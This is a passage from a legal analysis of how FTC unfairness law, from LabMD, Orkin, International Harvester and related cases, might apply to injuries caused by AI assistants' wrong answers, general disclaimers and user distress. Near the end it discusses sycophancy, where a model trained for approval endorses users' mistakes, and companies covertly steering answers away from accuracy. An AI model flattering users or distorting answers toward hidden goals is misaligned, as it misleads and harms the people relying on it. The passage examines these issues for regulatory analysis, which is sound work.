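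A complaint that an assistant "could" worsen users' delusions would probably fail for the same reason as the first complaint against Kochava. The Commission would need an estimate of the risk or documented cases. Those cases could involve another company's assistant, if the two products were similar in the features that caused the harm.

### Orders must name specific conduct

The Commission ordered LabMD to adopt a comprehensive data security program "reasonably designed" to protect patients' information. Judge Tjoflat held that the order was unenforceable. *Appeals Court Curbs FTC's Enforcement of Security Standards* (2018), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the central passage, in which the court objected that the order "contains no prohibitions" and that it required a complete overhaul of LabMD's security to meet "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness".

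Tjoflat was concerned about the penalties for violating an order, which by then could reach $41,484 a day. Punishing a company under an order too vague to follow could deny it due process. A narrower complaint might have led to a valid order, such as one requiring LabMD to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorized programs.

For an AI company, an order to "take reasonable steps to protect users in crisis" would have the same defect as the LabMD order. An order not to release any version that fails a specified test on medicine doses would be much safer from legal challenge. The problem is smaller in a settlement, because the company has agreed to the terms and normally does not ask a court to review them.

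Tjoflat also wrote that an unfair practice must both injure consumers and violate a well-established legal standard from a statute, the Constitution or court-made law. In LabMD's case, the court found that standard in negligence law. Winmill refused to add this requirement because Section 5(n) does not contain it. The requirement would rarely protect a company whose careless testing led to a poisoning, since negligence law covers that, but it could defeat a case about emotional dependence.

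The result could therefore depend on which court hears the case. A company that challenges a Commission order can file in any circuit where it does business or used the practice, so the maker of a product sold nationwide could choose the Eleventh Circuit. If the Commission sues in federal court instead, it can often choose California, where many AI companies have their headquarters and *Neovi* is binding.

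### Which harms from AI assistants qualify

The table sorts seven harms by how readily they count as substantial injury. It does not cover whether users could have avoided the harms or what benefits the company could claim.

| Harm | Strength | Rule that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Financial loss from a wrong answer | Clear | Monetary harm counts, and small losses to many users add up |
| Physical injury from health advice | Clear | Health and safety risks count |
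| Self-harm | Clear | Health and safety risks count, but causation will be in dispute |
| Delusional episode | Arguable | Illness counts, but subjective harm alone does not |
| Emotional dependence | Arguable | Subjective harm needs a tangible injury alongside it |
| Loss of skill | Weak | Speculative harm does not count |
| Insult or offense | Weak | Emotional impact does not ordinarily count |

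Financial loss is the simplest case when the user can document the amount. If an assistant gives the wrong deadline for appealing an insurance decision and the user loses a $3,000 claim, the injury is $3,000. Missed opportunities are harder to value. *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025) lists the meaning of "substantial injury" in automated lending among the questions that official guidance leaves largely unresolved. An assistant that wrongly tells people they don't qualify for a loan raises a similar difficulty, because some of them would not have got the loan anyway.

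Self-harm is a physical injury and sometimes fatal, so a company could hardly dispute that it is substantial. The company would instead argue that its product did not cause the injury. Under *Neovi*, the Commission would have to show that the injury was a predictable consequence of what the company did.

Psychosis is an illness, so a serious delusional episode is closer to a harm to health than to hurt feelings. A court as cautious as the Eleventh Circuit was in 2016 would probably still look for consequences that other people can verify, such as a hospital admission, a lost job, or savings spent on an imaginary invention. The Commission would have a weak case if a user only believed something strange for a few days.

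A person who enjoys talking to a companion app every evening has suffered no injury, but one who becomes so emotionally dependent on it that they stop going to work has lost wages. The difficult cases are people who withdraw from their friends but suffer no loss they can document. The Commission could cite Winmill's reasoning that intangible injuries count. But that reasoning depended on the law's long record of protecting privacy, and the law protects friendships and spare time much less. The Commission might do better to count subscription fees, if it could show that a manipulative feature kept people paying when they wanted to leave.

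Loss of skill is a weak basis for claiming substantial injury, mainly because it happens slowly and is hard to measure. A programmer who has relied on an assistant for three years may write worse code without it, but may never have to work without it. The injury would become concrete if, for example, a trainee nurse let an assistant do all the dose calculations and then failed a licensing exam. Even then, the Commission would have to show that the company's conduct, and not just the trainee's habits, caused the injury.

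An insulting answer is similar to an offensive advertisement, which the FTC gives as an example of something that ordinarily doesn't cause substantial injury. The insult could still help support a case based on harm to health, for instance if an assistant abused a user who had just described a plan for suicide.

### How often serious harm occurs

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress. The percentages below come from its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The numbers of people are based on 800 million weekly users, a figure that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave that month, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*.

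| What users' conversations showed | Share of weekly users | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some users appear in more than one row, so adding the rows would count them more than once. Multiplying a row by 52 would not give a yearly total of users, because the same person may show signs of distress in many weeks.

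OpenAI described these estimates as initial and warned that they could change materially as its methods improved. Rare conditions are hard to count because a detection system that catches most real cases will also flag some people who are well. Suppose that 2 in every 10,000 users had signs of psychosis or mania, and that the system caught them all but wrongly flagged another 5. The resulting estimate would be 0.07%, the same as OpenAI's, but five of every seven people flagged would be well. The system could also miss real cases, which would make the estimate too low.

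Even a perfect count would not show that ChatGPT had injured anyone. Among 800 million people, many would be psychotic or suicidal in any given week even if chatbots did not exist. People in distress may also be more likely to use ChatGPT, since it is available at any hour and has no connection to their families. It may calm some of them and make others worse, but both groups would be counted the same way.

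To show causation, the Commission would need to know what would have happened to similar people without the challenged practice. If a company had first released a new version to randomly chosen users, the Commission could demand the records in an investigation and compare how often signs of crisis appeared among users with and without it. Without such records, it could build a case from individual users' transcripts and medical histories, which might show that a person was well before months of conversations in which the assistant endorsed a growing delusion.

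OpenAI also published evidence about how its models respond, which is more useful for judging the company's conduct. Mental health experts compared a new version of GPT-5, which was then ChatGPT's default model, with the older GPT-4o on difficult conversations. The new version gave 39% fewer undesired responses in conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, and 52% fewer in those about self-harm and suicide. In an automated test on more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, it met OpenAI's standards 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous version of GPT-5.

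OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to produce bad responses, so failure rates in ordinary use would be much lower. The experts agreed on whether a response was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time. Even so, the improvement is evidence that a developer's choices can greatly change how often its assistant responds badly to people in distress. The Commission would still have to connect bad responses to injuries.

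### A hypothetical estimate of total injury

When the injury is financial, the Commission can estimate the total loss by multiplying the number of users exposed to the practice by the increase in the rate of harm and by the average loss.

A company releases a new version of its assistant even though its tests show that the new version often gets a tax deadline wrong. Over the next year, 20 million people ask about the deadline. Compared with the old version, an extra 1% of them get a wrong answer. One in ten of those people acts on it, and 30% of those who act on it pay a penalty, which averages $400.

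- Extra rate of harm: 0.01 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.0003, or 3 users in 10,000
- People harmed: 20,000,000 × 0.0003 = 6,000
- Total loss: 6,000 × $400 = $2.4 million

As in the dosing example, only the errors beyond those of the old version count. The total depends heavily on how many users act on the wrong answer. If 1 in 100 did so instead of 1 in 10, the loss would fall to $240,000.

The example also shows that the debate about "likely" leaves open whether likelihood is measured for each user or across all users. If the Commission brought the case before anyone had paid a penalty, the company could argue that harm was unlikely because each user had only a 0.03% chance of it. The Commission could reply that Section 5(n) refers to injury to "consumers", and that with 20 million people asking, thousands of penalties were practically certain. The Eleventh Circuit did not consider this argument in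 *LabMD*, which concerned a single exposed file. The Commission's reading fits the statute's plural wording and the Commission's long-standing rule about small harms to many people. But it would also make almost any defect in a very popular product "likely" to injure someone, so the Commission would still have to show that the total injury was substantial.

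## When an injury is reasonably avoidable

Once the Commission has shown a substantial injury, it must also show that consumers could not reasonably have avoided it. Section 5(n) does not define "reasonably." The Unfairness Statement explains the reason for the requirement, and courts have interpreted it in cases about loans, termite contracts and credit card fees.

### Why the law asks what consumers could have done

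In the Unfairness Statement, the FTC assumed that markets normally correct themselves. It expected shoppers to compare products and choose what suits them, so that sellers of bad products would lose customers. It did not want to "second-guess the wisdom of particular consumer decisions", but it would step in when a seller created or took advantage of "an obstacle to the free exercise of consumer decisionmaking".

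Some sellers obstruct consumers' choices by withholding basic facts. Drivers could not easily compare gasoline, for example, until the Commission required filling stations to post octane numbers on their pumps. Other sellers use coercion. In a case against the Arthur Murray dance studios, which the FTC cited, teams of salesmen refused to let a customer leave the room until the customer signed a contract. A seller may also exploit people who are especially easy to influence, such as cancer patients looking for a cure.

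A seller can take advantage of an obstacle it did not create. For example, medical advice is hard to check, and an AI company could exploit that difficulty by releasing a model it knows to be unreliable on medicine.

The FTC also recognized that consumers could avoid almost any injury if they spent enough money, by hiring independent experts to test every product before buying it or by suing for damages afterward. It noted that both may be too expensive for individuals. Similarly, someone who uses an AI assistant to understand a lease could pay a lawyer to check each answer, but would then have little need for the assistant.

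### Three leading cases

In 1984 the Commission adopted the Credit Practices Rule, which restricted harsh terms in consumer loans. These included confessions of judgment, in which borrowers agreed in advance that the lender could win a court judgment against them without a hearing, and wage assignments, which let the lender collect directly from the borrower's employer. A lenders' trade association and South Carolina's consumer affairs department challenged the rule, but the D.C. Circuit upheld it in *American Financial Services Association v. Federal Trade Commission* (1985).

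The Commission had found that borrowers would have gained little by reading the terms printed in their contracts and going elsewhere, because lenders used similar standard forms and did not bargain over what would happen after a default. Borrowers also had little reason to shop for better default terms, since few expected to default, and those who defaulted had usually lost a job or fallen ill. The court accepted this reasoning and refused to limit unfairness to deceptive or coercive conduct. It held that "market imperfections," as well as a particular seller's conduct, can hinder consumers' choices.

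In its case against Orkin, the pest-control firm that raised its fixed annual fees, the Commission described two ways consumers can avoid an injury. They can prevent the harm if they have reason to expect it and the means to escape it, or limit the damage afterward if they know how. The Eleventh Circuit agreed in *Orkin Exterminating Company Inc v. Federal Trade Commission* (1988) that Orkin's customers could do neither.

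The contracts did not warn customers that the fee might rise with inflation. After it rose, Orkin pointed to an "accommodation program" under which it eventually canceled the increase for about 21,500 people. But the program helped only customers who complained, and Orkin's form letter to them did not mention it. If a customer claimed to have a pamphlet promising that the fee would never increase, branch managers were to ask the customer to read out the exact wording, and to cancel the increase only if it matched. The court held that the program gave customers no real opportunity to limit their losses, because most did not know about it.

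Orkin also argued that customers could have moved to a competitor. Some competitors said they would take over the contracts at the old fee, but there was no evidence that they would keep it fixed for life, and their sample contracts allowed increases after a few years. Switching would also have taken time and effort. Suing Orkin wasn't a practical alternative either, because the increase averaged about seven dollars a year. *Defining Unfairness in "Unfair Trade Practices"* (Sawchak and Nelson, 2012) notes that one commissioner wrote separately that such lawsuits were uneconomical, and treated this as a market failure that justified the FTC's case.

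Gary Davis had better ways to avoid the harm, and he lost his case. In 2007 he applied online for a Best Buy credit card issued by HSBC. The advertisement offered $25 in reward certificates and said that "other restrictions may apply", but did not mention a $59 annual fee. The fee appeared toward the end of a scrolling text box, where only the heading of a privacy statement was visible without scrolling. Davis ticked a box to accept the terms without reading them, and learned of the fee from a brochure that arrived with the card.

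In *Gary Davis v. HSBC Bank Nevada, N.A., et al* (2012), the Ninth Circuit held that Davis had two chances to avoid a credit card fee. The advertisement's disclaimer and the bold headings on the application gave him reason to look for fees, and he could have abandoned the application. After the card arrived, he had 90 days to close the unused account for a full refund. Davis objected that closing it would hurt his credit score. The court answered that a way to avoid an injury does not have to be "convenient or costless", as long as it is "reasonably possible".

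An AI company would probably cite *Davis* first, because the court expected so much of the customer. But Davis sued under a California statute that borrows the federal standard, and the FTC took no part. Two years earlier, the same court had been more generous to consumers in *Neovi*, the case about unverified checks. It held that victims had suffered an unavoidable injury even if their banks later reimbursed them, because getting the money back took time and trouble. The court may have treated the cases differently because Davis had chosen to deal with HSBC, while the victims in *Neovi* had never heard of Qchex.

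Users of an AI assistant have usually chosen the product, as Davis did. However, Davis could have found the fee by scrolling down, while users cannot look up in advance which of an assistant's answers will be wrong. A refund also does less to remedy a poisoning than to remedy a fee.

### Four questions to ask

No court has set out the requirement in quite this form, but the decisions turn on four questions:

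1. Did the consumer have reason to expect the harm?
2. Did the consumer have a means of avoiding it?
3. Was the cost of using that means tolerable?
4. Was the consumer free to use it?

If the answer to any of these questions is no, the consumer could not reasonably have avoided the injury. Suppose a traveler asks an assistant whether a passport with four months left on it is valid for a trip abroad, and the assistant says yes. But the country requires six months, so the airline turns the traveler away and a $900 ticket is wasted.

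The traveler probably knew that assistants sometimes make mistakes, but had no reason to doubt this answer. Under *Davis*, a general hint of trouble might be enough to make the injury reasonably avoidable. *International Harvester* is more favorable to the traveler because its test is whether people understand that they need to take precautions.

A traveler given the wrong entry rules could have avoided the harm by checking the rules the country's embassy publishes. Someone who asks an assistant to translate a lease from a language they cannot read has no such source. Their only check may be to hire a translator, which is close to the FTC's example of hiring an expert.

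Checking the embassy's website would have taken the traveler a few minutes, which is little compared with $900. The company's argument would be weaker if users had to check every answer this way, because they would be doing the work they wanted the assistant to do.

The traveler could have checked before buying the ticket, so the injury was reasonably avoidable. It would not have been if the assistant could make purchases and had bought a non-refundable ticket without asking first.

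The company would therefore have a good argument that the passport injury was reasonably avoidable, and the main dispute would be whether the traveler had reason to expect the error. For the lease, the company would also have to explain how the user could have checked the translation at a reasonable price.

### How much trouble is too much

The decisions do not settle how much effort or loss consumers must accept to avoid an injury. Beales describes an FTC case against John Zuccarini, who registered about 6,000 misspelled versions of popular web addresses. Visitors who mistyped an address landed on a site that opened new advertising windows whenever they closed one. They could escape by spending up to twenty minutes closing windows, or by turning off the computer and losing their work, but the Commission still alleged that the practice was unfair.

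Some state courts have expected far more of consumers. Sawchak and Nelson report that a Maryland court rejected a tenant's claim because she could have moved to a different apartment, and that Maine's highest court rejected a claim because the plaintiff could have read his contract more closely. Both courts applied their own states' statutes, so neither decision binds a federal court. The Maryland ruling is hard to reconcile with *Orkin*, where even the effort of finding another pest-control firm counted in the customers' favor.

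The FTC also considers avoidability when it decides which cases to pursue. In 2010 it closed an investigation of LimeWire, the file-sharing program that had exposed LabMD's patient records, partly because users of some older versions might have been able to avoid sharing sensitive files. The maker of an AI assistant could make a similar argument if users had been able to turn off the feature that harmed them. The Commission would then have to ask whether ordinary users knew that the setting existed and why they might need it.

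### Not using the product, or switching to a rival

Being able to stop using an AI assistant does not always make harm from its mistakes reasonably avoidable, though an AI company might argue that it does. If it always did, the Commission could almost never protect a willing customer. The Commission found both International Harvester's and Orkin's practices unfair, even though farmers could have avoided Harvester's exploding fuel by not buying its tractors and Orkin's customers could have canceled their termite protection. More than 42,000 Orkin customers did cancel, for reasons that the record does not give.

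A customer can reasonably avoid harm by declining a product if they know about the danger and can do without the product or get its benefits elsewhere. *Davis* fits this description because the terms disclosed the fee and the plaintiff could have paid with another card. A user who knows that an assistant is unreliable on medicine doses can read the package or call a pharmacist, and still use the assistant for everything else. Avoiding one type of question is much less of a burden than giving up the assistant, so a company would have a strong defense if its users actually knew which questions to avoid.

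The defense is weaker when people did not choose to use the assistant. A customer whose bank answers all questions through a chatbot would have to change banks to avoid it. People who never use an assistant can also be harmed, for instance when someone else's assistant sends them a false bill. The Commission took a similar view of "spoofing", in which a spammer puts a stranger's address in the "from" line and the stranger's inbox fills with returned mail and angry replies. Beales writes that anyone with an email account was vulnerable, and he does not suggest that people should have given up email.

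Switching to a rival helps consumers avoid an injury only if the rival's product lacks the same defect. In *American Financial Services*, borrowers gained little by changing lenders because the contracts were so similar. In *Orkin*, the court upheld the Commission's decision without a trial because the company had produced no evidence that competitors offered the same lifetime price. An AI company that argues users could have switched should expect to show that competing assistants were safer in the relevant respect, perhaps with test results for several assistants on the same medical questions.

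Users can avoid an injury by switching to a safer assistant only if they know it is safer. In the dosing example, the parent had no reason to look for a competitor's product or return to the older version, because the company had not disclosed its test results. Users may also have months of saved conversations and instructions that they cannot easily move to another product, much as Orkin's customers had the trouble of finding a new firm.

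If every assistant has the same defect, the Commission's case is stronger on avoidability but weaker on the rest. The company would say it did nothing wrong by releasing the model, because nobody in the industry knows how to prevent the error. The Commission would need to identify something the company could have done differently, such as blocking answers about children's doses until it had fixed the problem.

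### Beales and Herrine on consumer choice

Beales values this part of the test because it keeps the Commission from imposing its own preferences on the public. He thinks that when informed people choose fast food or fast cars, the Commission "should respect that choice", even though one could argue that these products do more harm than good and that the government should ban them. In his view, unwise choices are a reason for consumer education, and only Congress should decide whether to take the choice away.

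The law professor Luke Herrine, in *Unfairness, Reconstructed* (2025), accepts part of this. If people knowingly accept a harm, they may not regard it as an injury, or they may think the benefits are worth it. He objects to how readily regulators have assumed that people had a choice. From about 1980, he argues, they believed that consumers could avoid almost anything if they had the necessary information and sellers competed for their business. That overlooks people who do not understand what they are agreeing to, even when the terms are clear. It also overlooks markets where a few companies dominate, or where switching is expensive. (A footnote on his first page announces that anyone who continues reading has agreed with his arguments.)

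Herrine treats avoidability as a matter of degree, so regulators have to decide how much effort to expect from consumers in a particular market. If employees at one shop in a neighborhood shout homophobic abuse, he would not expect gay customers to shop elsewhere, even if doing so were easy. He might expect more effort from someone choosing between two complicated products with different advantages.

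Beales could reply that this brings back the problem the test was meant to solve, because commissioners would decide how careful people ought to be. Herrine answers that regulators must still prove an injury, and must base their judgments on the interests consumers are trying to pursue and on policies legislatures have already adopted. These requirements constrain the commissioners but leave them more discretion than Beales would allow. Still, commissioners probably can't avoid the judgment entirely, since Congress wrote "reasonably avoidable" and not just "avoidable".

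Beales and Herrine also disagree about the statute. Beales says the main purpose of the modern unfairness power is to protect "consumer sovereignty", the idea that informed customers discipline sellers through what they buy. Herrine points out that neither the wording of Section 5(n) nor its legislative history requires this interpretation. He knows of only one judge who tried to hold an agency to something like it, Judge Tamm, in his dissent in *American Financial Services*. He concedes that some phrases in the Unfairness Statement support Beales, but considers them too vague to set a clear standard, and the Statement is not binding.

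Herrine is right about the text, but Beales has more support in the case law than Herrine suggests. The Unfairness Statement justified the test by appealing to consumer choice, and the courts in *American Financial Services* and *Orkin* repeated that justification. The court in *Davis* went further and rejected an unfairness claim because the customer could have made a different choice. Herrine also relies on courts' past deference to the Commission, but courts can no longer defer in the same way after *Loper Bright*.

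The two approaches would often lead to the same result for AI assistants. If a company concealed tests showing that its model got children's doses wrong, Beales would probably agree that parents could not have avoided the injury. He accepts the Commission's decision against International Harvester, which had also kept quiet about a danger. The case is harder if the company published the results on page 140 of a technical report. Beales writes that there would have been no violation in *International Harvester* if consumers had "access to sufficient information to avoid the risk", and the company would say that the report provided it. Herrine would ask whether it is reasonable to expect the parent of a sick child to find that page.

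## Whether warnings make an assistant's errors avoidable

When a wrong answer injures a user, the company will usually defend itself first by pointing to its on-screen notice that the assistant can make mistakes. Whether that notice made the injury avoidable depends on what a warning must achieve. The Commission considered this question most fully in *International Harvester*, a case about tractors.

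### The tractors and the hidden hazard

International Harvester built about 1.3 million gasoline tractors after 1939. The fuel tank sat just above and behind the engine, so the engine and the hot air from the radiator heated the fuel. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of International Harvester Company* (1984), gasoline starts to boil at about 95 degrees Fahrenheit. If vapor formed faster than it could escape, pressure built up in the tank and kept the rest of the fuel from boiling, so it got hotter. When a driver loosened the cap, the pressure dropped and the fuel boiled all at once. In one company test, the geyser rose twenty feet and the tank lost seven gallons. The fuel could scald the driver, and a spark from the generator could ignite it.

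The evidence covered more than 90 of these incidents. Twelve caused serious burns, and one of those victims died. Harvester acknowledged two more deaths in fires that might have started the same way.

Drivers could prevent a geyser by keeping the cap tightly closed while the tractor was hot or running, but they had reasons to open it. Some older models had no fuel gauge, and high pressure could make the engine sputter and stall as if it were running out of gasoline, so the same pressure that made opening the cap dangerous also led drivers to check the tank. One farmer loosened the cap several times a day to stop the tank from hissing, and was later caught in a geyser. Harvester's own engineers commonly removed the caps during tests.

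Harvester began receiving reports of geysers in 1955 and learned of the first injury in 1957. By 1963 injured customers were suing. The Commission held that from 1963 on, Harvester knew enough to owe its customers a warning, but the company took another seventeen years to send an adequate one.

| Year | What Harvester did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Described the hazard in a bulletin to dealers | Dealers generally did not pass bulletins on to customers |
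| 1963 | Added an instruction to new manuals not to open the cap on a hot or running tractor | Owners of older tractors did not get it, and it did not mention geysers |
| 1976 | Put a similar instruction on a fuel tank decal | Few tractors carried it, and it still did not describe the hazard |
| 1980 | Wrote to about 630,000 customers, described the eruption and offered a free cap that prevented it | The Commission found this warning adequate |

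### Why the silence was unfair but not deceptive

The Commission called Harvester's silence a "pure omission", meaning that the company had said nothing about the subject and the circumstances gave its silence no particular meaning. Selling the tractors implied only that they were reasonably fit for use, which they were, because accidents were so rare.

The Commission also worried that treating silence alone as deceptive would require too many disclosures. Buyers have mistaken beliefs about many things, and a seller cannot know which ones matter to which buyers. A company selling canned beans might have to disclose their sodium content and its policy on trade with Chile. Because deception law does not weigh costs against benefits, the Commission could demand disclosures that did more harm than good.

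One commissioner dissented on this point, arguing that the number of injuries was the wrong measure because the risk was present every time a farmer used the tractor, and the company's engineers had called it "a definite safety hazard" in 1964. The majority answered that forty years of accident records were the best available measure of risk.

Under the unfairness test, the Commission could consider how severe the burns were and how little a warning cost. The 1980 campaign cost about $2.8 million, or less than $5 for each customer who received a letter. A clear warning in the manual might have cost less and still been sufficient.

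Harvester's best defense was that drivers could have avoided the injury by leaving the cap alone, as common sense and the newer manuals advised. The FTC replied that it also matters whether people "understand the necessity" of taking a precaution. Farmers knew that gasoline burns and kept flames away from the tank, but they did not know that opening the cap could cover them in boiling fuel.

The Commission issued no order, because Harvester had already warned its customers and had stopped making gasoline tractors.

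### What the case requires of a warning

Under *International Harvester*, a warning must reach the people at risk and make clear what could happen to them. The Commission, quoting a Florida court, added that the warning must be forceful enough to make a reasonable person take care in proportion to the danger. The 1963 manual told drivers exactly what not to do, but the Commission still found it incomplete, partly because drivers who did not know the reason for the instruction would take it less seriously.

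The company does not have to warn about every hazard. The Commission refused to order Harvester to disclose all safety hazards on its farm equipment, because it could not define "safety hazard" precisely enough to avoid a list of every possible accident. Long lists of warnings also make the important ones harder to find.

Much like Harvester in 1963, the company in the dosing example knows about a specific and serious defect that its users do not know about. An adequate warning might read: "Do not use this assistant to work out a child's medicine dose. In our tests it often gave ten times the correct amount." The company could display it whenever someone asked about a dose. A parent who read it would know which answers to distrust, why, and what to do.

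The company would point out that farmers had never heard of fuel geysers, while almost everyone who uses an AI assistant has heard that it makes mistakes. But farmers knew in general that gasoline was dangerous, and the Commission did not consider that enough. A parent may likewise know that assistants sometimes get facts wrong without suspecting that this one regularly multiplies doses by ten.

### Notices and terms of use

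In 2025, a line of small type below ChatGPT's text box read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Anthropic and Google placed similar lines near the text boxes in Claude and Gemini. The wording was the same whether the user asked for a poem or a drug dose. A person talking to an assistant by voice might miss the warning because they aren't looking at the screen.

The companies gave fuller warnings in their terms of use. OpenAI told users not to treat answers as their only source of facts or as a substitute for professional advice. Anthropic told users not to rely on Claude's answers without independently confirming their accuracy, and warned that a detailed answer could look right and still be wrong. Anthropic's warning is better than the line on the screen because it explains how an error can escape notice. But a warning in the terms reaches only people who open them, much as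 Harvester's 1958 bulletin reached only dealers.

### The argument against general notices

The case against relying on a general notice can be set out in five steps:

1. To avoid injury from a wrong answer, a user has to check that answer or decide not to act on it.
2. Checking every answer would take so long that the assistant would lose most of its value, so users have to choose which ones to check.
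3. To choose well, they need some indication of which answers are likely to be wrong.
4. A notice that appears in the same words under every answer gives no such indication.
5. The notice therefore does not, by itself, make the injury reasonably avoidable.

The third step is the easiest to dispute. A company could reply that users don't need to know which answers are wrong, because they can decide which ones to check by how much they matter. Someone using a chainsaw doesn't know which cut will slip, so they are careful with all of them. Similarly, a user can ignore a possible mistake in a film recommendation but check a medicine dose or ask a professional. OpenAI asked users to do this when it told them, in ChatGPT's notice, to check "important info".

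The reply works well for some injuries. A parent knows that the dose of a medicine matters, the package often lists the correct dose, and a pharmacist will usually answer questions by phone for free. If the assistant made dosing errors no more often than other kinds of errors, the Commission would struggle to show that the parent could not reasonably have checked the dose.

A warning works less well when the user cannot see that an answer is important. Someone who asks how to store homemade garlic oil may think of it as a cooking question. If the assistant recommends keeping the oil in a jar on the kitchen shelf, it can cause botulism, a sometimes fatal form of food poisoning. The user would have no more reason to check that answer than one about how much garlic to use.

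Even when users can tell which answers matter, checking them all may be a lot of work. Suppose a user asks 100 important questions a year, five of them about medicine doses, and each answer takes ten minutes to check. The assistant gets one of the five doses wrong and everything else right.

- With only a general notice, the user has to check all 100 answers: 100 × 10 = 1,000 minutes, or almost 17 hours, to catch one error.
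- With a specific warning about doses, the user has to check five: 5 × 10 = 50 minutes.

The company could have saved this user about 16 hours a year by disclosing what it knew. Few people would spend that much time, and the law requires consumers to make only a reasonable effort to avoid harm.

Users can realistically ask a pharmacist instead of an assistant, but professional advice is a less realistic alternative for a question about a tax return or an employment contract, where an hour may cost hundreds of dollars. Many people use an assistant because they cannot afford that. A company also weakens its argument that users should have gone to a real expert if its advertising compares its assistant to one. The slogans the Commission collected for its July 2026 proposal include "Like an expert in your pocket".

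A general notice therefore works best as a defense when the stakes are obvious, a reliable source is close at hand, and the company knows of no particular weakness. It is weakest when the company knows that errors are concentrated in one area but warns only that mistakes are possible. If the company knows of no such pattern, it has nothing more specific to disclose, and the Commission would probably have to challenge its testing instead.

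### Experiments on disclaimers and stated uncertainty

*"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on whether warnings change what people do. In it, 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. In some versions, the engine expressed doubt in the first person, with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". People who saw these phrases agreed with the engine less often and answered more questions correctly. The improvement seemed to come from fewer people accepting wrong answers, though some still did. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect, which was not statistically significant.

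Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested a disclaimer and two other interventions in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* Their 400 participants solved logic problems from a law school admission test or estimated quantities in pictures. They answered each question alone, saw advice from a language model, and then answered again. The interventions made people less likely to follow bad advice, but generally did not make them better at telling good advice from bad. In some conditions, people became more confident after making the wrong choice about whether to trust the model.

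These results support the argument against general notices, with some qualifications. A warning that lowers trust in every answer prevents some injuries, but it also leads people to reject correct answers. Doubt about a particular answer is more useful, provided the model expresses it when it is likely to be wrong. If the model states a tenfold overdose with complete confidence, the parent gets no help. Both studies used short online tasks in which a mistake had no serious consequences, so a parent with a sick child might check more carefully, or might be too rushed to check at all.

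The Commission would learn more from a test of the company's own notice. A company can show different warnings to randomly chosen users and record how many open a source or ask a follow-up question. If the company had run such a test, the Commission could obtain the results in an investigation. A finding that the notice barely changed users' behavior would be strong evidence that it did not enable them to protect themselves.

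### Medical disclaimers in the answers themselves

Assistants can also include warnings in their answers, where users are more likely to read them. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) measured how often models from several companies did this when given 500 health questions and 1,500 medical images. They counted a response as having a disclaimer only if it acknowledged that the AI was not qualified to give medical advice. Telling the user to see a doctor was not enough.

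| Type of request | Earlier models | 2025 models |
|---|---|---|
| Health questions | 26.3% with a disclaimer (2022) | 0.97% |
| Medical images | 19.6% with a disclaimer (2023) | 1.05% |

The models included disclaimers more often in answers about mental health than in answers about emergencies or drug interactions, although a mistake about drug interactions can quickly be fatal.

The decline in disclaimers does not prove that users became less safe. Newer models are more accurate, and in the study, models that interpreted images more accurately gave fewer disclaimers. Some answers without a disclaimer may still have told the user to see a doctor. A standard disclaimer in every medical answer would also have the same weakness as the notice under the text box, because it would appear with correct and incorrect answers alike.

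The figures matter more if a company relies on warnings as its defense, because it would have to explain why it let the most visible warnings disappear and kept a general line in small type. Greater accuracy is a good explanation only for subjects in which the model has become accurate. If the model was still inaccurate about doses, the company should have kept the warning on those answers.

### The July 2026 proposal on suppressed accuracy

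The FTC gave its view of AI disclaimers in a policy statement it proposed on 1 July 2026 by a 2–0 vote. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump had directed the agency to issue a statement on state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The proposal concerns deception, but its reasoning about what users expect and which disclaimers they notice is also relevant to whether users can avoid an assistant's errors.

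In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) says the core of the deception theory is the Commission's argument that AI companies have promised, directly or by implication, to give the best answers their technology and resources allow. Under this theory, a company that secretly steers answers toward another goal breaks that promise, whatever its motive.

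The Commission's main example is a company that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers in order to correct what its developers regard as "historical injustices". Another is a company that changes its model's answers to comply with Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which the Commission says could push developers to suppress correct results that affect some groups more than others. According to BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive*, all but one of the examples are hypothetical. The real one is an ordinary false advertising case about a tool that was supposed to replace customer service staff.

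#### Buried disclaimers

Under the FTC's proposed policy statement, a company can avoid liability by telling users that its model puts other goals ahead of the ones they would expect. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) describes the standard as fairly demanding. A disclaimer buried in the terms of service does not count, and a single disclosure that the company later moves to the fine print is unlikely to be enough. The further the model departs from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure must be. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* points out that the Commission otherwise gives little guidance on what makes a disclosure adequate.

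If the Commission applied the same standard to avoidability, companies could not rely on their terms of use to show that they had warned users. The reminder under the text box that the assistant can make mistakes would be better evidence, because it is always visible. But it would still have to change what users believe about the answer they are reading, and it may not do that.

#### Hallucinations and deliberate steering

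The Commission's proposal is concerned with deliberate design choices that put another goal ahead of accuracy. It does not treat ordinary errors as deceptive, such as when technical limits cause a model to "hallucinate", or state false things as fact. Sayyed, a former FTC official who criticizes much of the proposal, calls this a sensible limit and wants the Commission to expand on it.

The distinction would leave most wrong answers outside the proposal. If the dosing errors were an accident of training, the company would not have steered the model toward anything, and the Commission would have to rely on unfairness or on an ordinary false claim. Sycophancy is harder to classify. A company that trains a model to win users' approval has chosen a goal other than accuracy, and it may know that the model will sometimes endorse users' mistakes. But it may have believed that approval was a good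 measure of helpfulness and accuracy. The Commission would have a stronger case if the company's own tests had shown that approval and accuracy conflicted and the company had kept the training unchanged.

#### Objections to the proposal

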